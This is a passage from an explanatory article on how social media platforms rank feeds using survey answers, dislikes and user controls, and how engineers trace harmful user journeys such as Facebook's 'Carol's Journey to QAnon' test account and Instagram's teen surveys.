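| Friend's photo | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

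The guide now ranks first. If the weight were below about 0.43, the bait would have stayed on top, so someone still has to decide how much a good answer should count relative to a comment.

### The interest survey on Facebook Reels

In 2026 Meta described a system of this kind for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day Meta asks users in a random share of viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, then converts each to a yes or a no, which removes some of the noise. A small model, which Meta calls the User True Interest Survey model, learns to predict the yes or no from the main ranking model's predictions and some new inputs about the user and the video.

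Meta uses the predictions in both final ranking and retrieval. In final ranking, they are an extra input to the value formula, which gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. In retrieval, they help rebuild each user's profile of interests and serve as training labels for the models that pick candidates. Using them in retrieval matters because a survey term in the final formula can't help a niche video that retrieval never found.

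Meta compared the new model with its old rule for guessing interests from behaviour. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%, precision from 48.3% to 63.2% and recall from 45.4% to 66.1%. Social Media Today made the gain look much larger than it was by comparing the old precision, 48.3%, with the new accuracy, which it gave as "more than 70%".

The three measures together imply that users reported a match about 39% of the time. For 1,000 surveyed videos, the results would look roughly like this:

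| | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 369 | 411 |
| Correct | 178 | 260 |
| Wrong | 191 | 151 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Always guessing "no match" would have been right for 61% of the videos, slightly more often than the old rule. The new model is clearly better than that, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are still wrong. This may be why Meta gives the score only a modest influence.

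Meta also tested the system on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. The change in ratings is the least surprising result, since the system was designed to improve them. The rise in engagement suggests that the old ranking was missing videos that people were glad to watch and react to. Meta also reports better retention, but gives no figure for it and doesn't say how long the test ran.

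The survey may be hard to game, but predicted answers are easier to game. If the model has learned that videos with many expected shares tend to get good answers, a creator who finds a trick for getting shares will also raise the predicted answer. Fresh surveys should eventually expose the trick if they cover enough of the videos that use it.

### Asking whether people would come back

In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, asked users right after a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They asked separate samples of users the more familiar questions of whether the video matched their interests and whether it was worth their time. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers across 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025.

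To correct for non-response, Bakhshi and colleagues estimated π(X), the chance that a person with characteristics X would respond. The characteristics included age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. They chose the estimates so that

Σ (Zᵢ − π(Xᵢ)) Xᵢ = 0,

where Z is 1 for a person who responded and 0 for one who didn't. For each characteristic, the total among actual respondents must therefore equal the total that the estimates predict. They then weighted the answers, as in the example of heavy and light users, and limited the most extreme weights.

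They first checked whether a user's answer helped predict if that user would come back the next day. The baseline model already used the user's last 28 days of activity, what they had done that day and how they had reacted to the video. The table also gives AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen user who returned above a randomly chosen user who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

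| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Yet Meta credits the Reels system, which uses the question about interests, with improving retention. Both findings can be true, because a question can be poor at predicting which users will return and still help find videos that make them slightly more likely to return.

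Conversely, users' answers could predict tomorrow's visits very well without showing which video to recommend. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" after almost any video, and someone about to go on holiday may answer "unlikely" after a good one. The baseline's 28 days of history should account for some of the habit, but not for the holiday.

For ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to tell likely answers from unlikely ones, leaving out neutral answers because they made it less accurate. It uses engagement predictions, facts about the content, past interactions and negative feedback to estimate p, the chance that the user would give a positive answer. The system then changes the ranking score as follows:

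- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus α.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise it leaves the score alone.

With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.05, one with p = 0.50 is unaffected, and one with p = 0.10 loses 0.14. The researchers set the upper cutoff so that 80% of the videos above it would get a positive answer. For the lower cutoff, they accepted only 60% of the videos below it getting a negative answer, so about two in five of the videos that qualify for a demotion don't deserve one. That is a good reason to keep the penalty small near the cutoff.

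They tested the change for 14 days.

| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" clicks | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Bakhshi and colleagues label these changes both as percentages and as percentage points. Percentages seem more likely, since sessions per user is a count. If so, the change produced about three extra sessions for every 10,000, and the margin of error only just excludes zero. The fall in complaints is much larger and more certain. The system seems better at removing videos people dislike than at giving them new reasons to visit. The researchers list only the statistically significant changes, and they say two weeks is too short to establish an effect on users' long-run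 value.

A more basic doubt is whether the question measures benefit, since it asks people to predict what they will do, which is close to what the company wants to know. A person can truthfully say they will come back for more of something they wish they could give up. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, an impulsive self keeps scrolling after the thoughtful self has had enough, so a person could give a high answer while benefiting very little. Answers to "Worth your time" predict the next day's visit less well, but that question is closer to asking about benefit.

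### Wording and weak predictions

Small changes in wording can produce different answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, participants in the workshop often got different results when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger people in general. Participants also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so it doesn't separate good posts from adequate ones very well. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, as in a survey that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

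This sensitivity lets a team try several innocent-sounding questions and keep the one whose answers justify a demotion it already favours. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the question might still be a good one, but the answers would be weak evidence that users had independently asked for the policy.

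The predictions are also weak. One platform at the workshop reported that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real ones. If half of all answers were positive and the model predicted "yes" half the time, that correlation would mean 60% of its predictions were right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This accuracy can improve the average feed over billions of rankings, but it is a poor guide to what one person thinks of one post. The Reels figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 for Meta's new model and 0.14 for its old rule, though the comparison is rough because the questions may have been very different.

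Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers about returning shared very little information with any of the usual engagement signals. They present this as a strength, since the answers add something new, but it may also be one reason the predictions of those answers are weak. A model that has to guess the answers largely from engagement can recover only part of the new information. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects and users than for others. For example, a model that does well on cats may do badly on politics until engineers collect more answers about politics.

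Surveys also can't establish whether a post is true. Someone who believes a false story about a miracle cure may honestly rate it as informative and worth their time. Adding the predicted answer to the ranking would then help the story spread. How often this happens is unclear. But when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%, as Cunningham and colleagues report from internal documents. Such a fall is possible even if the answers are unreliable about truth, as long as they favour misinformation less than the engagement terms do. A platform would still need fact-checkers for the false stories that people like.

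### Controls that few people use

User controls, such as "see less like this", "mute this word" or "block this user", let people give feedback at any time, whereas surveys collect it only when the platform asks. But Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that most controls are used by only 1% or 2% of users.

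People who leave their settings alone aren't necessarily happy with them. Meta tested a control that hides the number of likes on a user's posts. When the control was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case. In the first case at least, most people apparently kept the setting they found, so the figures reflect the effort of changing a setting more than how many people want to see likes. Making controls easier to find can greatly increase their use. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by methods such as prompting people and putting the control on every item.

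Engineers can also spread the effect of a few clicks across many users. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) explains how Facebook did this with its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons. A person might like or comment on posts every day but press one of these buttons once a month. A press can also be ambiguous, since "Show Less" on a cousin's photo of a new convertible could mean fewer posts from the cousin or fewer about cars.

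Facebook's system turns each user and each post into a list of numbers, much as LinkedIn's retriever does. It first learns to predict common actions such as likes and shares, then adjusts what it has learned using the rare "Show More" and "Show Less" presses. Meta trained the model on "Show More" against "Show Less", so it estimates which of the two a person would choose if they had to choose one. Models of this kind usually treat an action as a positive example and its absence as a negative one, but if only one post in 10,000 gets a "Show More", a model trained that way will predict almost zero for everything and hardly affect the feed.

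The model can make a usable prediction even for someone who has never pressed either button. But the people who press them chose to take part, unlike the people in a random survey. If they are mostly heavy users who are tired of politics, the model may show less politics to others who would have kept it.

### Dislikes and organised reporting

The most widely used negative control is a small X in the corner of a post. Pressing it removes the post, and the platform can treat the press as mild evidence that the post was bad. In early 2012, by contrast, YouTube counted a dislike as engagement and moved the video up. Stray told Hendrix that people use the X far more than other controls, and that their use of it closely matches what they would say if asked. Even so, Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

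That year Facebook trained a model to predict these dislikes and used it in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues, citing internal papers, report that users' ratings rose compared with the ordinary feed, by 3.3% for "worth your time", 3.9% for helping them understand political issues and 4.3% for leading to useful political discussion. The share of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. The higher ratings are better evidence than a fall in dislikes would have been, because the survey questions were separate from the signal Facebook had added.

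A dislike is much easier to abuse than a survey answer, because anyone can press the button as often as they come across a post. A 2019 study of Twitter found that some people reported or dismissed tweets to benefit themselves, their account or a cause. A group that coordinates such reports, sometimes called a brigade, can bury a post that ordinary readers value.

Platforms can limit how much influence one user or group of users has, or give each user a trust score. Suppose reviewers have upheld 60% of past reports from one set of users and 5% from another. If each report is weighted by that rate, twenty reports from the first set count as 20 × 0.6 = 12, while two hundred from the second count as 200 × 0.05 = 10. Platforms have explored using such scores to decide whether to demote a post at once or send it to a human reviewer first. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its reviewers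 see first. False reports do less harm this way because a person still makes the decision.

Trust scores have weaknesses too. A new user has no record, and a patient group can build a good one by reporting honestly until it needs to report dishonestly. The scores also depend on the reviewers, so if reviewers tend to misread one community's slang, its members' accurate reports will count for less.

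### Do words or actions show what people want?

A platform that lets answers and dislikes override engagement assumes that what people say deserves some weight against what they do. Economists have traditionally given more weight to revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, than to stated preferences, which people report. People lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and they may give answers that make them look good.

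In an online discussion of whether recommenders serve their users' interests, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender made a practical case for relying on behaviour. The engineer didn't know how anyone would measure whether recommenders serve those interests, but was certain that people would prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a random selection. Another participant doubted even this, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended. A third suggested that Netflix could ask people whether it was improving their lives and check how the answers related to their use of autoplay. It could also give less weight to whatever people watched late in a long session, and see whether they then began to search for things themselves.

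The engineer agreed that what people say they want differs from what they watch. They say they want uplifting documentaries, then watch reality shows about crime. But only a small fraction of users rate anything, and few will work to improve an app that takes up a tiny part of their day. The engineer asked whether Netflix, if it followed people's stated preferences and more of them cancelled, should conclude that they had never really wanted Netflix. The engineer also argued that because the company earns money from subscriptions, not hours of viewing, it should serve people well as long as they spend their money on what they want.

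The subscription argument has some force because it separates Netflix from a feed that earns advertising money from every extra minute. But a subscription is one decision about a whole service. It shows that a person expects the service to be worth more than its price, and a viewer who would prefer twice as many documentaries may still expect that. The cancellations are harder to interpret. Some people might leave because the documentaries bored them, which would show that their stated preference was mostly an aspiration. Others might leave because they had watched what they came for. Netflix could learn something by asking former subscribers a few months later whether they missed the service.

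Twitter users favoured the ranked feed less clearly in their answers than in their behaviour. Milli and colleagues audited the ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 participants, they collected the top ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the participant about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed, but the survey answers favoured it by only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, those from the ranked feed scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those from the chronological feed.

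Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the answers. They scored each of a participant's roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked feed. But almost all of the political improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about equally common in both feeds.

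The researchers largely avoided this with a small change to the rule, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. Hostile content fell sharply, and the feed no longer leaned further towards the reader's own politics. This is useful to engineers because the tie-breaker only decided between tweets that the person had rated equally, so it didn't override anyone's answers. But the platform, not the user, chose what the tie-breaker should favour.

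The simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. A full-sized pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a row is tiring. Most importantly, nobody used the simulated feed day to day, so the study doesn't show whether people would leave, which was the Netflix engineer's question.

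The dispute becomes easier to handle if engineers consider each type of behaviour separately. Epstein and colleagues compared the personal values that X users reported, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in the posts they acted on. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their stated values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly matched at all, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. In Twitter's 2023 code, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Engineers could therefore bring the feed closer to what users say they value by lowering the weight on replies, without asking users anything. The evidence for this is thin, since the study recorded only 961 actions with usable labels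 and replies made up about 7% of engagement, but X has enough replies to check the finding itself.

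## How do engineers find the user journeys that end badly?

Item-level surveys and demotions each deal with a single video or post, but some harm comes from the number and order of recommendations, even when a reviewer would pass every one of them. A teenager may find one video about losing weight useful but be worse off after watching two hundred. To find such cases, engineers have to study the user journey, which is the sequence of recommendations and actions that leads a user to an outcome over days or months.

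### Repetition, drift and averages

Suppose the harm from dieting videos grows with the square of the number a person sees in a week. If every user sees 3, each suffers 3² = 9 units of harm. If a tenth of users see 30 and the rest see none, the average is still 3 videos, but the average harm is 30² ÷ 10 = 90 units. Engineers can't use item scores to distinguish these two feeds, because both show the same videos equally often.

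Drift occurs because a ranking system learns from people's responses to its own recommendations. Take a user whose feed is 2% dieting videos this week, and who engages with them twice as readily as with anything else. Suppose the platform sets next week's share of dieting videos equal to their share of this week's engagement. If the share is now s, next week's share is

s′ = 2s / (1 + s).

The odds of a dieting video, s/(1 − s), therefore double every week. The share rises from 2% to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and, in the sixth week, 57%. Every prediction along the way may still be accurate. If someone engages with dieting videos only 10% more readily than with others, dieting videos would take about 41 weeks to reach half the feed. Engineers deliberately mix subjects in real feeds, which slows the growth.

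People can also enter this loop by engaging with posts they dislike. A Facebook researcher noted in December 2019 that people who commented on posts to complain didn't realise the ranking would count their comments as meaningful engagement and show them similar posts, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*.

Averages can hide all of this from a team testing a change. If everyone starts with the same exposure to something harmful, and the change raises it by 10% for a tenth of users without affecting the rest, average exposure rises by only 1%. If exposure falls by 1.1% for the others, the average hardly moves. The team could look separately at the most exposed users, but it would first have to know what to count. Engineers have four main ways to work that out.

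| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts that follow recommendations | Where the software leads an account that behaves in a set way | The account accepts more than most people would |
| Logs traced back from a bad outcome | What real users saw and did beforehand | Many people with a similar history come to no harm |
| Surveys of bad experiences | How common an experience is, and among whom | People forget, misjudge or don't answer |
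| Interviews | How a journey felt and what the person tried to do about it | Too few people to show how common it is |

### Carol Smith's first week on Facebook

In 2019 Facebook researchers created an account for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative American. They called their report "Carol's Journey to QAnon", after the conspiracy theory that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers. They had the account follow a few verified or high-quality pages, such as those of Fox News, Trump and Melania Trump, and then engage only with what Facebook recommended.

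VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* quotes the report's timeline, which became public through whistleblower Frances Haugen's complaint to American regulators. Page recommendations turned towards polarising content within one day and included conspiracy theories within two. The first QAnon recommendation came in less than a week. The researchers had chosen nothing for Carol more extreme than mainstream Republican politics.

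A parallel account for a liberal American, "Karen Jones", began to see "Moscow Mitch" memes within days. The nickname mocked the Republican senator Mitch McConnell for blocking bills meant to protect elections from foreign interference. The memes were partisan but much less extreme than QAnon. With only one account on each side, the researchers couldn't tell whether Facebook generally led conservatives further than liberals or whether Carol's starting pages happened to be linked to more conspiracy groups.

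According to The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*, a researcher created the first account, the Indian one, on 4 February 2019 to see Facebook as a person living in Kerala would. For three weeks the researcher followed every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or explore a page. The feed filled with hate speech, false news and celebrations of violence. The Federal describes photos of beheadings and doctored images of Indian air strikes on Pakistan. A false report that bombing had killed 300 terrorists appeared in a recommended group called "Things that make you laugh". The researcher wrote of seeing "more images of dead people in the past three weeks" than in an entire lifetime.

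During those three weeks, a militant attack in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers and brought India and Pakistan close to war, according to PBS. Almost any Indian feed would have become more violent that month. The researcher would have needed a second account that started in the same place and ignored every recommendation to separate Facebook's contribution from the effect of the news.

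All three accounts also accepted far more recommendations than a person would, so they can show that a path exists but don't measure how many people take it. Suppose a path to a conspiracy group takes five steps. An account that follows every recommendation will get there. A user with a one-half chance of accepting each step gets there once in 32 tries, and a user with a one-in-ten chance gets there once in 100,000. The real odds may be higher, because users receive many such invitations and someone who has taken four steps is probably more likely than average to take the fifth.

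Engineers can learn more from the method by running many accounts and changing one behaviour at a time, for instance by having one group of accounts like items while another only watches. Outside researchers can also study this question. *Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) examined how a user's earlier interactions change what a platform puts on the home page.

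### What Facebook did about it

A Facebook spokesperson told CBS News that the Carol study had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon from the platform. An employee who left in late 2020 wrote in a farewell post that the company had known for more than a year that its recommendations could quickly lead people to conspiracy theories and groups. The employee said Facebook had hesitated to ban or filter groups like QAnon until "just last week" because senior staff feared how the public and policymakers would react. The Markup points out that critics outside the company had warned in 2018 that promoting groups would spread polarising content.

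Facebook also tried restricting one path by which users reached groups. QAnon supporters had been inviting people to groups in bulk, and one member sent more than 377,000 invitations in under five months, or roughly 2,500 a day. Before the 2020 American election, Facebook limited each user to 100 a day. That would have cut this member's invitations by about 96% without anyone having to judge posts. Facebook later removed the limit because it had significantly reduced the growth of groups, according to an internal report that VICE quotes.

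I find the reversal more telling than the delay. By then Facebook had a measure that was easy to apply, didn't require deciding which beliefs were acceptable, and would hardly have affected someone inviting a few friends to a gardening group. But the company evidently counted group growth as a benefit even when some of it came from bulk invitations to people with little connection to the sender.

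### Tracing the logs back

Engineers can pick a bad outcome, such as a ban for spreading conspiracy theories, collect the records of users who reached it, and trace their paths backwards.

Facebook mapped the journey of one "producer" of conspiracy content, meaning someone who makes and spreads it. According to the Daily Dot, he opened his account in 2006 and posted harmlessly about daily life and politics. He started a wellness business in 2009, and in 2012 he began mixing conspiracy theories into posts about his business and life. By January 2020 he was promoting QAnon outright. Slate's *Facebook Papers* describes what appears to be the same man, a chiropractor who had nearly 40,000 followers when Facebook banned him in November 2020 for livestreaming conspiracy theories about QAnon and the election. The Daily Dot found him still using Facebook's products almost a year later.

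A three-week test account could not have shown a change that took fourteen years. The map also suggests a motive that a classifier judging one post at a time would miss. Facebook's paper says producers constantly look for new ways to gain influence, and that money can motivate them as well as ideology or religion. If conspiracy posts brought this man patients, a demotion would have deterred him only if he lost more from it than he earned from the posts.

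Such maps are easy to over-interpret because the engineers chose the person for how the story ended. Suppose 80% of users who end up promoting QAnon once joined a wellness group, compared with 8% of all users. Wellness groups would look like an important early step. But if only one user in 1,000 ends up promoting QAnon, the chance for a member of a wellness group is

0.80 × 0.001 / 0.08 = 0.01.

Ninety-nine percent of the groups' members never reach the bad outcome. To learn whether the groups matter, engineers need to compare each user who reached it with users of the same age, country and habits who didn't. Even then, they may only have found what such people like. They can test whether the groups contribute to the outcome by recommending them less often to randomly chosen users and seeing whether fewer of those users reach it.

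### Asking people about bad experiences

Logs and test accounts reveal only outcomes that someone has thought to look for, but surveys can reveal others. From 27 June to 8 July 2021, Instagram ran the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey. It surveyed almost 240,000 users, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group CCDH. Instagram's slides on the results became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024).

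An existing survey covered experiences that broke Instagram's rules. BEEF covered a broader set of 22 issues, drawn from interviews, user reports, app reviews and other sources. The issues included bullying, unwanted nudity, self-harm, feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts, too many adverts, and the app crashing. The researchers asked each person whether they had experienced five of the issues, chosen at random, in the last seven days, longer ago or never. People who reported a problem then answered questions about one, such as how often it had happened, where on Instagram it happened, and what they did next. The researchers could also compare the answers with records of each person's activity on the app.

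About 52% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about in the past week. That figure isn't a rate of harm, because it includes frozen apps as well as threats. The breakdowns are more useful. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, compared with 14.6% of boys. Users aged 13 to 15 also had the highest rates for 8 of the 22 issues, more than any other age group.

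The survey also accounted for how often people had each experience. When the researchers multiplied that frequency by the share of people affected, complaints about too many political posts rose from 12th place to 7th. A team that counted only the people affected would have given the issue too low a priority.

Instagram asked the same questions of a holdout group that hadn't received the year's well-being changes. Compared with that group, users with the changes reported seeing disturbing violence less often and having less trouble posting, but they worried more about how Instagram might use their data. A team that measured only violence would have missed the privacy result. The survey was large enough to detect differences of one percentage point.

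Meta's leaders have been less confident in the survey. Claims Journal (2026) reports that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". His criticism is fair for the exact percentages, because people misremember when things happened and the researchers knew the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who finished. But users in the holdout and the ordinary group should misremember in similar ways, so the errors affect the comparison between them less. The gap between girls and boys is also too large to dismiss unless there is some reason to think girls exaggerate more.

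Mosseri also said that much of the explicit content came through private messages, according to ChannelNews' *Court Documents Reveal Teen Exposure To Explicit Content On Instagram*. A better feed wouldn't fix that. The survey asked where things happened, which helps ranking engineers separate the problems a better feed could fix from those it couldn't. Unwanted sexual advances came through messages 68.6% of the time. Of those who had seen self-harm, 31.9% had seen it in the feed or in Stories, where Instagram has more control over what people see.

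A survey will still miss people whose journey changed their judgement. Someone who has come to believe in QAnon won't report seeing false information when a QAnon post appears.

Interviews can help explain survey answers. A girl who feels worse after using Instagram can tell a researcher which accounts she followed first, when her feed changed, and whether she tried to change it back. Engineers can turn these details into survey questions or log searches. When Facebook released internal slides on teenagers, it said in added notes that the results were based on participants' subjective perceptions and couldn't establish whether social media affects well-being. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but interviews do have these limits.

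### Instagram and eating disorders

Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025; Deccan Chronicle ran a longer version) describes an internal Meta study that combined a survey with a record of what people saw. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then hand-labelled a sample of the posts each teenager had seen over three months. Posts counted as "eating disorder adjacent" if they prominently displayed certain body parts, explicitly judged body types, or contained material about disordered eating or negative body image.

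| | Often felt bad about their bodies (223) | Other teenagers (926) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder adjacent posts | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All provocative content, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The first figure would average about 4.7% across all 1,149 teenagers, which makes it hard to see that it was more than twice as high for one in five of them.

These posts didn't break Instagram's rules, and the company's screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers weren't very surprised, because the company had built the tools to catch violations and had only recently begun work on a classifier for this kind of content. Until it had one, Instagram couldn't demote these posts reliably or count how many each teenager had seen.

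The researchers stressed that they couldn't establish causation. The posts may have made teenagers feel worse. Teenagers who already felt bad may instead have sought out such posts or lingered on them, and the ranking then showed them more. Or something else, such as a sport in which weight matters, may have led to both.

A third factor, such as sex, could produce such a gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of girls and 10% of boys often feel bad about their bodies, and that body-focused posts make up 9% of girls' feeds and 2% of boys' feeds, regardless of how they feel. In a sample of 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys, those who feel bad would see an average of 7.3% and the others 5.1%, even though the posts have no connection with feelings among girls or among boys. The real gap is much wider, and sex alone is unlikely to explain it, but several such factors together might explain part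 of it.

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content, since most of what people see comes from the feed rather than searches. The study does support this, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the ranking. To find out, Meta could show fewer of these posts to a random half of a large group of teenagers, then ask the whole group the same question some months later.

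I don't think a platform needs to wait for that result before acting. Even if unhappy teenagers seek out the posts, a feed that shows them three times as many may make things worse, and Meta's own advisers had supported limiting such posts. Meta says it has halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers see on Instagram since July 2025. That figure doesn't show whether the most exposed teenagers saw half as much, or whether any of them felt better.

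### Training a recommender to protect its most exposed users

A ranking system trained to reduce average exposure may do so by reducing it for people who hardly needed the help. For example, we could count the dieting videos that each of ten users sees in a week.

| | Eight light viewers | Two heavy viewers | Average of all ten | Average of the worst-off two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 each | 12 and 20 | 4.0 | 16 |
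| Change A | 0 each | 12 and 20 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Change B | 1 each | 8 and 16 | 3.2 | 12 |

Both changes cut the average by 20%, but only change B helps the heavy viewers. The last column shows conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, calculated here for the worst-off fifth.

Singh and colleagues built this measure into a recommender. As *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, they trained it to earn positive feedback while limiting users' cumulative exposure to items that pose a health risk. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the total result of a series of actions. In simplified form, such a system tries to maximise

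average positive feedback − λ × CVaR(total exposure),

where λ sets how much feedback the platform would give up for a given reduction in exposure. Training repeats three steps:

1. The system produces many sequences of recommendations and adds up the feedback and the exposure in each.
2. It finds the sequences with the highest exposure, say the worst 5%.
3. It makes recommendations from sequences with good feedback more likely, and risky recommendations from the worst 5% less likely.

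A video about dieting can therefore keep its place in most feeds but lose it in the feed of someone who has already seen thirty like it. Engineers also don't need to know in advance who is vulnerable, because the system picks out the most exposed sequences itself. *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, 2025) tested CVaR and two related methods for a different purpose, to improve recommendations for people whom ordinary training serves badly, such as viewers of niche content.

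The method depends on a risk score for each item. If the tools that assign the scores miss 98.5% of the relevant posts, the method would protect the wrong people. It also learns from few examples, because by design only a small share of sequences count towards the penalty. High exposure doesn't necessarily mean that a user is at risk either, since the most exposed user may be a nurse who treats eating disorders.

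### Limits, spacing and resets

A simpler fix is to cap how often the feed recommends a theme. YouTube limits repeated recommendations to teenagers of certain kinds of video, such as videos that idealise particular body weights. It chose the categories with a committee of experts on children's media and development. Yalda Uhls, a committee member, said it's healthy for teenagers to choose what they watch because they are exploring their interests. A cap leaves them more choice than a ban would, because they can still see one such video or search for more.

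A cap also stops drift that demotion may only slow. In the earlier example, the odds of a dieting video doubled every week. A demotion that halved those odds each week would hold that user at 2%. But for a user who engages with dieting videos three times as readily as with other videos, the odds would still grow by half every week, and dieting videos would fill half the feed in about ten weeks. A cap of 5% would stop the growth at 5% for both users.

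Spacing is a weaker form of cap. If the feed must put at least four other videos between two on the same theme, that theme can't take up more than a fifth of what a person sees. Someone who watches 200 short videos a day could still see 40 on the theme. Spacing breaks up runs of similar videos and gives the user more chances to show an interest in something else, but it protects heavy viewers least.

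A reset discards what the platform has learned about a user, so recommendations start again from general popularity. This would suit someone who spent a month watching videos about a break-up and now wants to stop. But if a user's habits haven't changed, the loop starts again, and the user who began at 2% passes 50% again in the sixth week. A reset also helps only people who notice a problem and look for the button, and few people use such controls. Platforms could make resets more useful by offering one when someone begins to skip a theme they used to watch.

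### Are rabbit holes common?

Journalists and researchers often call a series of steadily more extreme recommendations a "rabbit hole". The three Facebook accounts seemed to get such a series within days or weeks. Studies of real users have mostly been more reassuring.

Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reports that researchers at five universities found that YouTube's recommendations don't necessarily lead people towards radical content. The researchers thought changes YouTube made in 2019 might be the reason. YouTube has claimed that its changes at least halved the watch time that racist, sexist and otherwise prejudiced videos got from recommendations, but it has published little evidence for this. If the claim is right, an audit from early 2019 and a later study could disagree and both be accurate.

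In the best experiments, published in 2025, Hu, Knox and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real videos and let people choose what to watch while giving them either slanted or balanced recommendations. The slanted recommendations had little short-term effect on political opinions. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes the study's realism as a strength but limits the conclusion to the issues and setting studied.

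This is good evidence against the idea that a slanted feed quickly changes the average viewer's politics. It is less relevant to Carol's journey, which took place on Facebook and involved groups as well as posts. The experiments measured opinions, while the Facebook accounts recorded what the software recommended. A short experiment also couldn't detect a change like the chiropractor's.

The experiments can also miss rare harms because they measure averages. If one user in 1,000 takes a harmful path, an experiment with 5,000 people would include about five such users, too few to noticeably change the average. On a platform with two billion users, the same rate would mean two million people.

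Researchers have tried to combine the strengths of both methods by auditing the accounts of real people. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023) point out that audits with artificial accounts often don't reflect how people behave. To see how well YouTube handled election misinformation, they had 99 volunteers install a browser extension that collected what the site showed them. Real histories make an audit more believable, but a sample of 99 people will rarely include the one user in 1,000 whose journey ends badly.

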